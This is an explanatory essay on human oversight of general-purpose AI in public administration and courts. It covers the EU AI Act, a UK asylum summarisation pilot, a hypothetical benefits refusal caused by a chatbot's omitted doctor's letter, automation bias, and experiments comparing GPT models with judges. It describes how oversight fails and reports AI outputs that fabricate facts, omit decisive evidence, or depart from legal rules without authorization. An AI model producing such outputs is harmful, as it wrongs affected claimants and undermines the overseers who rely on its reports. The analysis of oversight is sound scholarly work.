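# Human supervision of general-purpose AI outputs to protect fundamental rights and the rule of law

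## AI outputs, legal decisions and the meaning of human oversight

Human oversight of AI means that people deliberately monitor an AI system and can change what it does or what follows from it. Lawmakers and public bodies rely on it as a safeguard when officials use AI in work that affects people's rights. For example, the UK Home Office, which is responsible for immigration, has tried out a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) identify the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and warn that the Home Office's use of it could be unlawful. The tool does not grant or refuse asylum, but an official who reads its summary before deciding whether someone can stay in the country may never learn what the summary left out.

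### What general-purpose AI systems produce

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes a model from the system that contains it. *Article 3* of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-4o, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, contains such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. A tool that uses GPT-4o only to summarise asylum interviews may fall outside the legal definition of a general-purpose system, because it serves only one purpose. This makes little difference to the person checking the summaries, since the text comes from the same kind of model.

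The Act also distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its own work. A ministry that buys access to a chatbot is a deployer.

An output is anything the system produces that others may act on. In a public office it usually takes one of these forms:

- a summary, which shortens a file or a transcript;
- a draft, such as a letter or a judgment that a person may sign;
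- a recommendation, which proposes an outcome;
- a score, which places a person in a category or on a scale;
- an action, such as changing an entry in a payment register or sending an email.

Systems that take actions are often called AI agents. The European Commission points out that the term has no legal definition, but the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them.

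Public bodies used software to sort people long before chatbots. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes several such tools in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to class suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. It had one use and three possible outputs. Anyone with access to the records could compare the categories with what the suspects later did and estimate how often the tool was wrong.

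*General-purpose AI models*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts general-purpose models with models built for a single narrow task, such as spotting faulty components on a production line. The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. For a general-purpose chatbot, that description can be very broad. A deployer may choose to use the chatbot on benefit claims under one country's rules, even though the provider may never have tested it on them.

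Errors are also harder to see in prose than in a score, because a chatbot writes just as fluently when it is wrong. An invented date looks like a real one, and nothing in the paragraph shows that the system has left out a medical letter. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists false or fabricated information among the malfunctions it draws from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries.

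A general-purpose system has no single known error rate. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026) carries the report's description of AI performance as "jagged", in that systems that excel at hard mathematics still fail at some tasks that look simple. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the report's warning of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests cannot by themselves predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

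An office can measure how one tool performs on one task, as the Home Office did in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Technical specialists checked every summary before the pilot used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer republished on the Parallel Parliament website (*Asylum*). Of the officials who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them. The 9% figure includes only the faults that the specialists found, and it does not apply to another model or to a file full of bank statements.

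The pilot also shows why checking the tool's summaries reduces the time it saves. EIN, a British immigration law information service, reports that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case and that the Home Office saw no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. It also reports that the summaries lacked references to their sources. An official who doubts a sentence therefore has to search the transcript for the passage behind it.

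### A benefits claim from file to refusal

A hypothetical case shows how an AI output turns into a legal decision. A benefits office uses a chatbot to summarise claims and draft refusals. Mrs Lind applies for a disability allowance, and her 60-page file includes two letters from doctors. The second letter reports that her condition worsened in the spring, a change that entitles her to the allowance under the scheme's rules. Her claim goes through the following steps.

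1. **Set-up.** Before any claim arrives, managers write the instructions for the chatbot and decide which claims will go through it. A person could check the arrangement by running old claims, whose correct outcome the office knows, through the system.
2. **File.** A clerk scans Mrs Lind's papers and uploads them. A person could check that no page is missing or illegible.
3. **Summary.** The chatbot reduces the 60 pages to one and leaves out the second doctor's letter. A person could compare the summary with the file.
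4. **Recommendation.** Working from the summary, the chatbot proposes a refusal for lack of medical evidence. A person could test the proposal against the evidence and the conditions in the law.
5. **Draft.** The chatbot produces a courteous and well-organised refusal letter. A person could check whether the reasons in it are true and whether they answer Mrs Lind's main point.
6. **Sign-off.** A caseworker with the legal power to refuse claims approves the letter. This is the last check before the refusal takes effect.
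7. **Legal effect.** The office sends the letter. Mrs Lind receives no allowance, and the time limit for an appeal starts to run. A member of staff could still notice the mistake and withdraw the decision.
8. **Aftermath.** Mrs Lind can ask the office to reconsider or appeal to a tribunal, and auditors can examine a sample of past refusals.

The summary introduces the mistake by leaving out a fact that is in the file. The recommendation is based on the summary, and the letter is based on the recommendation, so both lack the same fact. A caseworker who compares the letter with the summary will find no fault, and has to go back to the file to find what is missing. A reviewer (the person who checks an output) can therefore work carefully and still miss the mistake by checking at the wrong stage.

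### What the refusal puts at stake

Mrs Lind is what the literature calls an affected person, someone whose rights or legal position the output may change. Fundamental rights are the basic protections that a constitution or treaty gives every person, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing. The rule of law is harder to define. *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025), by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, sets out what it means in practice. According to the Checklist, human rights protect individuals from arbitrary and excessive interference with their freedoms, while the rule of law limits public power and subjects its use to independent review. The Checklist is a non-binding guide for assessing a country's institutions. Even so, the Council of Europe's *The Rule of Law Checklist* reports that judgments of the European Court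 of Human Rights refer to it, and that the organisation's Committee of Ministers and Parliamentary Assembly both endorsed the new version in May 2026.

Public authorities may act only within the powers that the law gives them. In the benefits office, the caseworker, not the chatbot, has the power to refuse a claim. The refusal must also be based on the conditions in the statute, and Mrs Lind meets them.

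People affected by a decision should have an opportunity to be heard. Mrs Lind formally had one, since she sent in the doctor's letter, but nobody who decided her claim knew what was in it. She should also be able to learn why the office refused her. The Venice Commission accepts limits here. The European Court of Human Rights expects a tribunal to answer in detail only the arguments that are decisive for the outcome. Her worsening condition was the decisive argument, and the refusal letter doesn't mention it. The reason it gives, a lack of medical evidence, is clearly written but false.

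Equal treatment means that an authority treats similar situations alike and relevantly different ones differently. A neighbour with the same illness and the same evidence will get the allowance if the summary of his file includes the right letter. Human review does not automatically correct this inequality. The Venice Commission observes that bias can also arise when a human decision maker confirms a bias already present in the system.

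Finally, an independent and impartial court must be able to hear the dispute. A tribunal can correct the error in Mrs Lind's case only if she appeals in time, and the letter gives her little reason to suspect that the office overlooked her evidence.

For decisions that rest on AI, the Venice Commission also asks governments which parts of the decision the system makes and which parts people make. Going by its organisation chart, the benefits office could easily answer that the system prepares the decision and the caseworker makes it. Whether that is true in practice depends on what the caseworker does before she approves the letter.

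### In the loop, on the loop, and overseeing

Officials and engineers would probably call this caseworker a "human in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object that people use the phrase for arrangements with little in common, from an annotator who labels training data to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision can take effect without their action, and on the loop if the decision takes effect anyway but they could have prevented or changed it. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch.

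In Mrs Lind's case, the caseworker is in the loop because the letter waits for the caseworker's approval. Suppose the office replaces the chatbot with an agent that sends all refusals at midnight unless a supervisor stops them. The supervisor is then on the loop. The two arrangements may look much alike on a normal day, but when nobody is at work, the agent still sends its refusals, while letters that need a caseworker's approval pile up. Older scales of automation treat the move from required approval to a time-limited veto as one more step towards machine authority, whereas Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the person has.

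Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which process one examines. The caseworker is in the loop for the refusal, but nobody is for the summary, because the chatbot produces it and the next step uses it without anyone's approval. In April 2026 the British minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the Home Office had designed its summarisation tool with the "Human in the Loop" principle in mind, meaning that officials cannot use it to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). This assurance covers the asylum decision but does not establish who compares the summary with the transcript, a job that technical specialists did during the pilot.

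People on the loop can intervene at different times. Baum and Laux call oversight synchronous when the person can act before a decision takes effect, as the supervisor can before midnight, and asynchronous when the person reviews past decisions and changes how the system will behave in future. An auditor who finds Mrs Lind's case a month later may get the chatbot's instructions rewritten, which helps the next claimant, but the refusal of her claim stands until someone reopens it. Oversight can also be anticipatory, as when a manager forbids the system in advance to draft refusals where the medical evidence is in dispute, and revises that limit with experience.

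None of these positions amounts to oversight by itself. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. By their definition, a person who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgement is not an overseer. They conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in the loop. They also define oversight as a corrective role. The caseworker can still hold it, but she then has one role inside the process and another outside it, and the first may make her lose the critical distance she needs for the second.

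*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition of human oversight, which a larger group of researchers developed after a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity by which people try to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if harm becomes less likely and less severe. Baum and Laux both belong to the group, so its broad agreement with them is not independent support.

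Under this definition, oversight must be deliberate. A colleague who happens to notice the missing doctor's letter helps Mrs Lind, but the office has no oversight until it gives someone that task, the training for it and a place in the organisation from which to do it. Gaube and colleagues separate the task layer, where people and the AI system do the job, from the oversight layer, where people monitor the job and correct it. One person may work in both. To monitor well, overseers need relevant information and must notice the warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, and an intervention must be feasible in the time available.

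The EDPS uses two adjectives to mark what mere presence lacks. Oversight is "meaningful" when the person takes an active part that improves the system's decisions, with the power and the position to do so, instead of completing a formality. It is "effective" when this involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The definitions overlap, since both refer to better decisions. Still, "meaningful" mainly describes the person's part in the work, and "effective" describes the results. A caseworker who studies each file and freely rejects bad drafts does the kind of work the EDPS means by the former. If the scans are so poor that she misses the decisive page anyway, the oversight is not effective. (The UK legal test of "meaningful human involvement" borrows the adjective for another purpose, which is to tell a person's decision from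 a solely automated one.)

### How a person can be in the loop and oversee nothing

The caseworker in this example might have 80 letters to approve in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves less than six minutes for each. Her screen shows the summary and the draft, but the file is in a separate archive. She has to write a justification only when she rejects a draft. If she approves all 80, she is still indispensable under the causal test, because no refusal leaves the office without her approval, but every claimant receives the same letter they would have received if her post had been abolished.

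The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research, and they help show where oversight fails here. The system must give the reviewer a means to intervene. She must also have access to the information she needs, be truly free to override the output, and have intentions that fit the role, which here means trying to protect claimants from wrong refusals. The caseworker can intervene with a reject button, but she doesn't have time to get the information she needs. She is only formally free to override the output, and a daily target shifts her aim towards speed.

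Human review became a formality in two public schemes that used older technology. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisors could override the result, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, the authorities compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices based on the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. A general-purpose system adds another difficulty, because it gives the reviewer a persuasive account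 of the case before she has looked at any evidence.

One way to describe that difficulty is to ask, as Baum and Laux do, whether a person could form the same judgement by independent means or only through the system's picture of the case. The caseworker could open Mrs Lind's file, so in principle her judgement remains her own, but in practice, if she reads only the summary, all she knows about Mrs Lind is what the chatbot produced.

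Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, trace it to causes including workload, task complexity and interface design. Experiments have measured how often it causes reviewers to make mistakes.

The EDPS considers a process equivalent in effect to an automated one when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and it notes that some researchers call this "quasi-automation". The AI Act addresses the problem for high-risk AI systems, which it defines mainly by use. Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly and disregard or reverse them. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch because the provider must enable awareness of the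 bias, while the deployer controls several of its causes. For example, a provider can put a warning on the caseworker's screen, but the benefits office sets her workload of 80 letters a day.

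## The arguments for requiring a human check

Governments around the world have made human oversight central to their rules on public-sector algorithms, according to Green's (2021) critique of those rules, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. A caseworker who approves 80 letters a day without opening a file is formally part of the process, but Mrs Lind gains nothing from her presence. Whether that matters depends on why the law requires a person. The person might be there to correct mistakes, to give reasons that Mrs Lind can dispute, to make an exception in an unusual case, to answer for the decision, or because Mrs Lind has a right to a human judge. These purposes call for different people, since a clerk who can spot a missing letter may have no authority to refuse a claim.

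*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) makes a detailed case against a general requirement. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds no general justification for a right to have a person decide. He wrote before public offices began using chatbots, and he has in mind predictive tools that sort people in large numbers, for example by how likely they are to commit another crime. His objections still bear on all five arguments, though some objections apply to chatbots better than others.

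### Correcting the system's mistakes

The argument from error correction has three premises: AI systems make mistakes that harm people, a person who checks the output will notice some of them, and the checker will correct more mistakes than she introduces. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which all three hold. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance, and the authorities turned her down. The mistake was found only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

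It is doubtful, though, that checkers generally correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a benefits office issues 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 40% (the share of wrong outputs that she notices and corrects) fixes 40 of them. If her wrongful override rate (the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes) is 2%, she also spoils 18 of the 900 correct refusals, which leaves 78 wrong decisions instead of 100.

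Now suppose the office buys a better system, which gets only 10 refusals in 1,000 wrong. The same reviewer rescues 4 claimants and spoils about 20 correct refusals, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 10 to about 26. At these rates, review reduces errors only as long as more than one refusal in 21 is wrong. (This counts all errors alike. An office might reasonably decide that refusing a disabled person is worse than paying someone who does not qualify, and accept several errors of the second kind to avoid one of the first.)

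Huq thinks that human review usually makes things worse, and cites studies in which probation officers made a risk tool's predictions less accurate by overriding them. Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend human judgement, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, but they concede that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output.

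Still, a reviewer can improve on the system without being more accurate than it. She needs information that the system lacked or left out, or at least a tendency to make different mistakes. The probation officers were trying to predict future crimes, so they could not look up the right answer. The letter missing from Mrs Lind's summary, however, is in her file. Huq's evidence is therefore more relevant to second-guessing forecasts than to checking a text against its sources.

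### Two experiments with federal judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared a general-purpose model with experienced judges by repeating an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 law students. Participants acted as appeal judges in a war crimes case modelled on a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The question on appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at those crimes.

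Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant's character. Half the participants received an earlier ruling that supported the conviction, and the other half received one that supported reversing it. The defendant either regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His character was meant to be legally irrelevant, although Posner and Saran admit that a judge might take remorse as a sign that he had lacked criminal intent.

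Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The approximate shares below follow from the differences they report between groups.

| Share upholding the conviction | GPT-4o (100 runs) | Students (91) | Judges (31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports the conviction | 98% | 92% | 65% |
| Precedent points to reversal | 76% | 60% | 86% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 77% | 56% |
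| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 77% | 93% |

GPT-4o's rulings shifted with the precedent but showed no statistically significant response to the defendant's character. The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. They upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favored overturning it, though this may be due to the small sample.

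However, GPT-4o did not consistently follow precedent. It upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when the precedent pointed to reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding, perhaps because most real appeals fail and the model's training texts reflect that. The trial judgment was also too long for GPT-4o to process, so it worked from its own summary, which may have omitted subtler signs of the defendant's character. When the researchers later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 came out differently. Some newer models that could process the full documents responded to the defendant's character, and one of them, in one setting, was harder on the sympathetic defendant. In 12 of 14 reruns with other settings and models, the results were still closer to the students' than to the judges'.

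In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) turned from a war crimes appeal to a more ordinary case. They gave GPT-5 a car accident case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. A passenger had suffered severe injuries, and a court had valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap.

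Half of the judges sat in Wyoming, where a strict rule requires courts to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann treated this as the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party deserved more sympathy, producing eight versions.

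In all 200 runs, GPT-5 reached the result the designers considered correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy made no significant difference to either. The judges seem instead to have disliked the cap. Only 31% applied it, although the designers' reading of the law required it in 46% of their cases. They departed further from that reading under the South Dakota standard than under the Wyoming rule.

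Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota cases had a single right answer. The standard also lets a court consider where the injury occurred and where the parties' relationship was centred, and one judge chose Kansas because the passenger was treated there and the car was rented there. If that reading was permissible, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate uses of discretion, and the gap between the judges and GPT-5 is smaller. The judges also had 50 minutes and no clerks.

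The two experiments test whether a judge's own view is a good standard for correcting a model. They don't measure how often judges catch a model's errors, because no judge in either experiment checked the model's work. In the version of the war crimes case with the remorseful defendant and a supportive precedent, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only about 40% of the judges did. If those judges had reviewed the model's rulings and kept to their own views, they would have overturned about 60% of them, for a reason none of the judges put in writing.

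One result in the second study also favours human review. GPT-4.1, an older model, always selected the law of the parties' home state, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. The judges' mistakes were more scattered. A reviewer who knew the Wyoming rule could have spotted the model's fault after one or two cases, and correcting it would have fixed the other Wyoming errors.

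### Is consistency what judging requires?

Legal formalists think judges should apply only the existing law. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and the consequences of a ruling, and many realists think they should. A formalist would therefore say that GPT-5 did better than the judges, while a realist may think the judges' departures from existing law help keep the law tolerable.

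In the first study, Posner and Saran argued that GPT-4o's resemblance to law students counts against it, because anyone who thinks it judges better than federal judges must think the same of students. This argument is less decisive than they suggest, because students might be better at applying one precedent to a prepared file but worse at most other things a judge does, such as running a trial or recognizing which precedent is out of date.

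The two kinds of departure also deserve different treatment. Leniency towards a remorseful war criminal is hard to defend when the question is what prosecutors must prove, and no judge tried to defend it. A court can, however, openly give unease about the damages cap as a reason. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had collected their answers. A system that always applied the cap would have been consistent, but someone else would have had to notice that the cap was unjust and change the law.

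The value of consistency therefore depends on the legal task. New York law required judges to decide bail on one criterion, the risk that the defendant would flee. Posner and Saran describe a 2018 study which found that using a predictive model for these decisions could have cut the number of people jailed by 41.9% without increasing crime, partly because the judges also weighed the seriousness of the charge. Few important disputes have a single measurable aim like this. Mrs Lind's claim comes fairly close because the scheme lists its conditions, so a caseworker's freedom to depart from the law would add little.

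### Reasons that a person can dispute

The next argument applies even if an authority rarely makes mistakes. An authority that takes something away from a person must tell her the grounds and the evidence, because she cannot dispute the decision without them. Disputing it is useless unless someone with the power to change the decision listens. A human must therefore be able to explain the decision and reconsider it.

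In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron showed how automation had broken this sequence in the United States. Systems in California and Texas ended people's welfare benefits without telling them beforehand. The notices that did arrive often included little about the reasons, and the Colorado and Texas systems kept no record of the rules they had applied to each case. A claimant could still demand a hearing, but she had nothing specific to contest, and the official in charge might assume the computer was right.

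Citron wants every system to keep an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind each small step of a decision. She also wants hearing officers to receive training about automation bias and to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer.

Her most original point is that a court undervalues a safeguard if it counts the full cost but only the benefit to the claimant before it. US courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing what the person could lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce errors, and what it would cost the government. Suppose an expert would charge $30,000 to find out why a program cut off benefits worth $5,000. The expense looks absurd for that case alone. But if the expert finds a fault that would have affected 1,000 other claimants, correcting it protects $5 million in benefits at almost no further cost.

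Huq objects that officials often give no reasons either. Police officers stop people in the street without writing an explanation, and the US Supreme Court turns down most appeals without giving one. People who do state their reasons may not give the real ones, as the judges' silence about sympathy in the first experiment suggests. Huq also argues that an automated decision does have reasons, which the designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal.

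That last point applies better to a risk score than to a chatbot. A designer can explain why a risk tool counts previous arrests, but nobody at the chatbot's developer decided that Mrs Lind's second letter was unimportant. Someone must compare the chatbot's stated reasons with the file before Mrs Lind can rely on them.

Huq also doubts that individual appeals reduce errors. People with undeserving claims will appeal too, and a reviewer cannot easily tell them from people with valid claims, like Catherine Taylor. Whether someone appeals may depend more on money and education than on the merits of the claim. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest their children's low but correct grades and win. Huq would rather spend money on testing the whole system and improving its data than on individual appeals.

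Testing whole systems can be combined with reviewing individual decisions, though. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) want regulators to test scoring systems, and they want individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge their own scores. Citron's point about cost also supports using both, because an office often learns of a fault in a system from an individual complaint. Huq accepts that individual review may help to find systemic problems, but he denies that this gives each person a right to such review.

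### Cases that nobody foresaw

Legislators write general rules in advance, so some cases will have features they did not foresee. Treating a person fairly in such a case means looking at her particular circumstances and sometimes making an exception. Philosophers of law call this ideal "individual justice". If software can only apply what its makers put into it, a human has to decide these cases.

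Citron would let agencies automate decisions where consistency matters most, but not those that leave room for discretion, for example where a law provides that an official "may" act or lets people plead extenuating circumstances. She also warns that agencies may choose cruder policies because these are easier to program. According to one legal services worker she cites, technology staff in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Solove and Matsumi add that automated decisions rely on what can be counted, and that this changes the nature of the decision.

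Huq points out in response that many laws leave no room for unforeseen facts. A driver who exceeds a limit of 50 miles per hour has broken the rule, however good her reasons. Discretion also harms people who are assigned a harsher judge by chance, and they are unlikely to see their treatment as individual justice. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which were in effect a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply and almost doubled in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

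He also questions the claim that people treat others as individuals while machines do not. Software can take in evidence about one person, and officials often rely on generalisations. He accepts a narrower worry, illustrated by a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who knows only this statistic may reasonably bet that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would normally have noticed if it had been another colour. Statistics may be good enough for forecasts, but they are a poor basis for blame. A benefits office that accused Mrs Lind's neighbour of fraud because many claimants like him had cheated would be punishing him without any evidence from his own conduct.

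Huq does not think machines should make decisions with an ethical or other normative component, now or in the foreseeable future. He observes that many questions in civil and criminal trials have such a component. Much of what judges do therefore falls outside his case against requiring a human decision.

General-purpose systems have weakened the premise that software will apply a rule mechanically. Unlike the software that Citron studied, a chatbot can read a letter about a family emergency and suggest an exception that nobody programmed. In the car accident study, GPT-4o and two Llama models from Meta avoided the damages cap somewhat as the judges did. The harder question is who authorized the software to depart from the rule.

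### Someone who answers for the decision

Public power belongs to the people and bodies the law gives it to. Others must be able to question, overrule and, if necessary, remove them from office. Nobody can discipline a chatbot or vote it out, so a human must make the decision, or at least adopt it as their own.

Citron found that programmers who translated legal rules into code for Colorado's benefits system changed some of the rules, and so made policy without the authority to do so. The system applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, although federal and state law forbade those limits. It also had officials ask applicants for food assistance whether they were beggars. No legislature had voted on these changes, and the public had no chance to comment on them. A manager can make similar changes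 in an afternoon by writing a few lines of instructions for a chatbot.

Posner and Saran raise a similar concern about courts. They point out that voters and politicians influence who becomes a judge, and fight over appointments because these matter. They doubt that people would accept rulings from a machine over which they had no such influence.

But someone can be responsible for decisions without checking each one. A minister answers for a department that sends out millions of letters, and a court can order an agency to pay compensation whether a clerk or a computer made the mistake. Putting a caseworker's name on every refusal may even do harm if she takes the blame for outputs she had no real power to change.

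The argument from responsibility therefore supports a human role at a different point from the argument from error correction. An identifiable official should choose the system, approve its instructions, know how it performs and be able to switch it off. On this argument, a person needs to check each case only where the law gives the decision to a particular office-holder, as it gives the decision on Mrs Lind's claim to a caseworker. If that caseworker signs whatever appears on her screen, she has in practice handed her power to the person who wrote the instructions, whom Mrs Lind cannot name.

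### The right to a human judge

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, for criminal charges and disputes over civil rights. Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar guarantee for rights under EU law. Those who find a right to a human judge in these texts reason that a tribunal consists of judges and a judge is a person, so a court that lets software decide is no longer a tribunal.

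Neither article contains the word "human". The Convention dates from 1950 and the Charter from 2000, and their drafters had no reason to rule out an alternative to human judges because none existed. Case law gives the argument some support. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity. It is difficult to see how a language model could have moral integrity, but the case concerned irregular appointments and the Court did not have to consider software.

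One could answer that the articles protect people's interest in independence, impartiality and a proper hearing, so anything that provides these should count as a tribunal. Posner and Saran's results give this some support, since the defendant's character affected the human judges' decisions more than GPT-4o's. But a court must be independent of outside pressure as well as impartial towards the parties, and a company can change its model between hearings without telling the court.

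Even if the right exists, Article 6 would give Mrs Lind a human judge on appeal but not necessarily a human caseworker. An administrative office need not be a tribunal, as long as a court with full power over the facts and the law can review its decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a comparable view of sentencing in 2016, when it allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score but not as the deciding factor.

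Langford writes in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* that reactions to "robo-judging" from a human rights perspective have been mixed and on balance negative. Part of the unease concerns dignity, the idea that the state must treat a person as someone with a point of view and not as an object to process. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on this idea in 2006 when it struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. On this view, a defendant deserves a judge who can understand what a prison sentence means to the person who will serve it.

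Huq finds dignity too vague to decide the matter and doubts that people always protect it better than machines do. A claimant who must explain her failings to a hurried official may feel humiliated, and might prefer an impersonal system that does not judge her. This is plausible for many routine claims, but it concerns only how she feels. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that she may feel comfortable even though nobody considers what she has to say. On this view, it matters little whether she meets an official in person, provided that someone with authority reads her answer and could change their mind because of it.

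### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq tentatively proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the common standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves the details of these requirements for later work. His use of "well-calibrated" is broader than the statistical one, which requires only that a tool's probabilities match what happens, so that about 20 of every 100 defendants given a 20% chance of reoffending do reoffend.

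The proposal directs effort towards faults that affect many people at once. If Catherine Taylor had sued under it, she would have had to show that the background check was a bad tool overall, not just that it was wrong about her. Huq accepts this consequence and compares it with criminal trials, where the "beyond reasonable doubt" standard already implies that a society will tolerate some wrongful convictions. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a convicted person can appeal on the facts of their own case.

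The right to a well-calibrated machine is also hard to apply to chatbots. Huq limits machine decisions to areas with plenty of past data and a definite outcome to predict. Investigators can compare predicted and actual reoffending, but they can't check a refusal letter in the same way until someone decides what makes one correct, which requires a person to read a sample of files. The right would therefore require human review, although by auditors rather than the caseworker. According to *Notice & Comment*, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Huq is telling governments to ask whether an automated system is better than what it replaces.

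### If AI made fewer mistakes than people

If careful testing showed that a system decided disability claims more accurately than caseworkers, the argument from error correction could lose much of its force, depending on the mistakes the system still made. Human review would still help if those mistakes were easy for a person to see, such as an unread page, or if one fault affected thousands of claimants in the same way. If the mistakes were rare and hard to spot, checking every decision would probably add errors, and the office would do better to audit samples.

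For some decisions, it makes little sense to suppose that a system makes fewer mistakes, because that requires knowing the right answers. In the South Dakota cases, even the people who ran the experiments disagree about them. Where a law asks what is reasonable or fair, a model that matches a fixed answer key has only reproduced the judgement of whoever wrote the key. The argument from individual justice still holds for these decisions, because people have to decide what counts as a good answer and keep deciding as new cases arise.

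Decisions need reasons in every setting, but a human does not always have to write them. A system more accurate than a caseworker could also keep better records and write clearer letters. Even if its error rate were low, a person it was wrong about would still need a way to show the mistake. The case for having a human hear the appeal depends on whether an automated appeal would consider that person's evidence or only repeat the first decision.

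The arguments from responsibility and from the right to a human judge depend least on how accurate the AI is. A legislature could lawfully give some decisions to software, but it would have to do so openly and keep an official accountable for the results. If Article 6 does guarantee a human judge, no success rate would justify replacing that judge with software, just as a government could not abolish defence lawyers by showing that prosecutors were nearly always right.

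## When the law counts a decision as made by a person

Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people extra rights when software alone makes an important decision about them. Those rights no longer apply once a person counts as having taken part in the decision. A benefits office that lets a chatbot refuse Mrs Lind's claim must tell her that the decision was automated and normally has to offer her a human review. If a caseworker approves the refusal letter, the office may owe her neither, even if the caseworker didn't read it.

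Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, an organisation that makes solely automated decisions must disclose this and give people meaningful information about the logic involved. In one case, a phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held in 2025 that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied.

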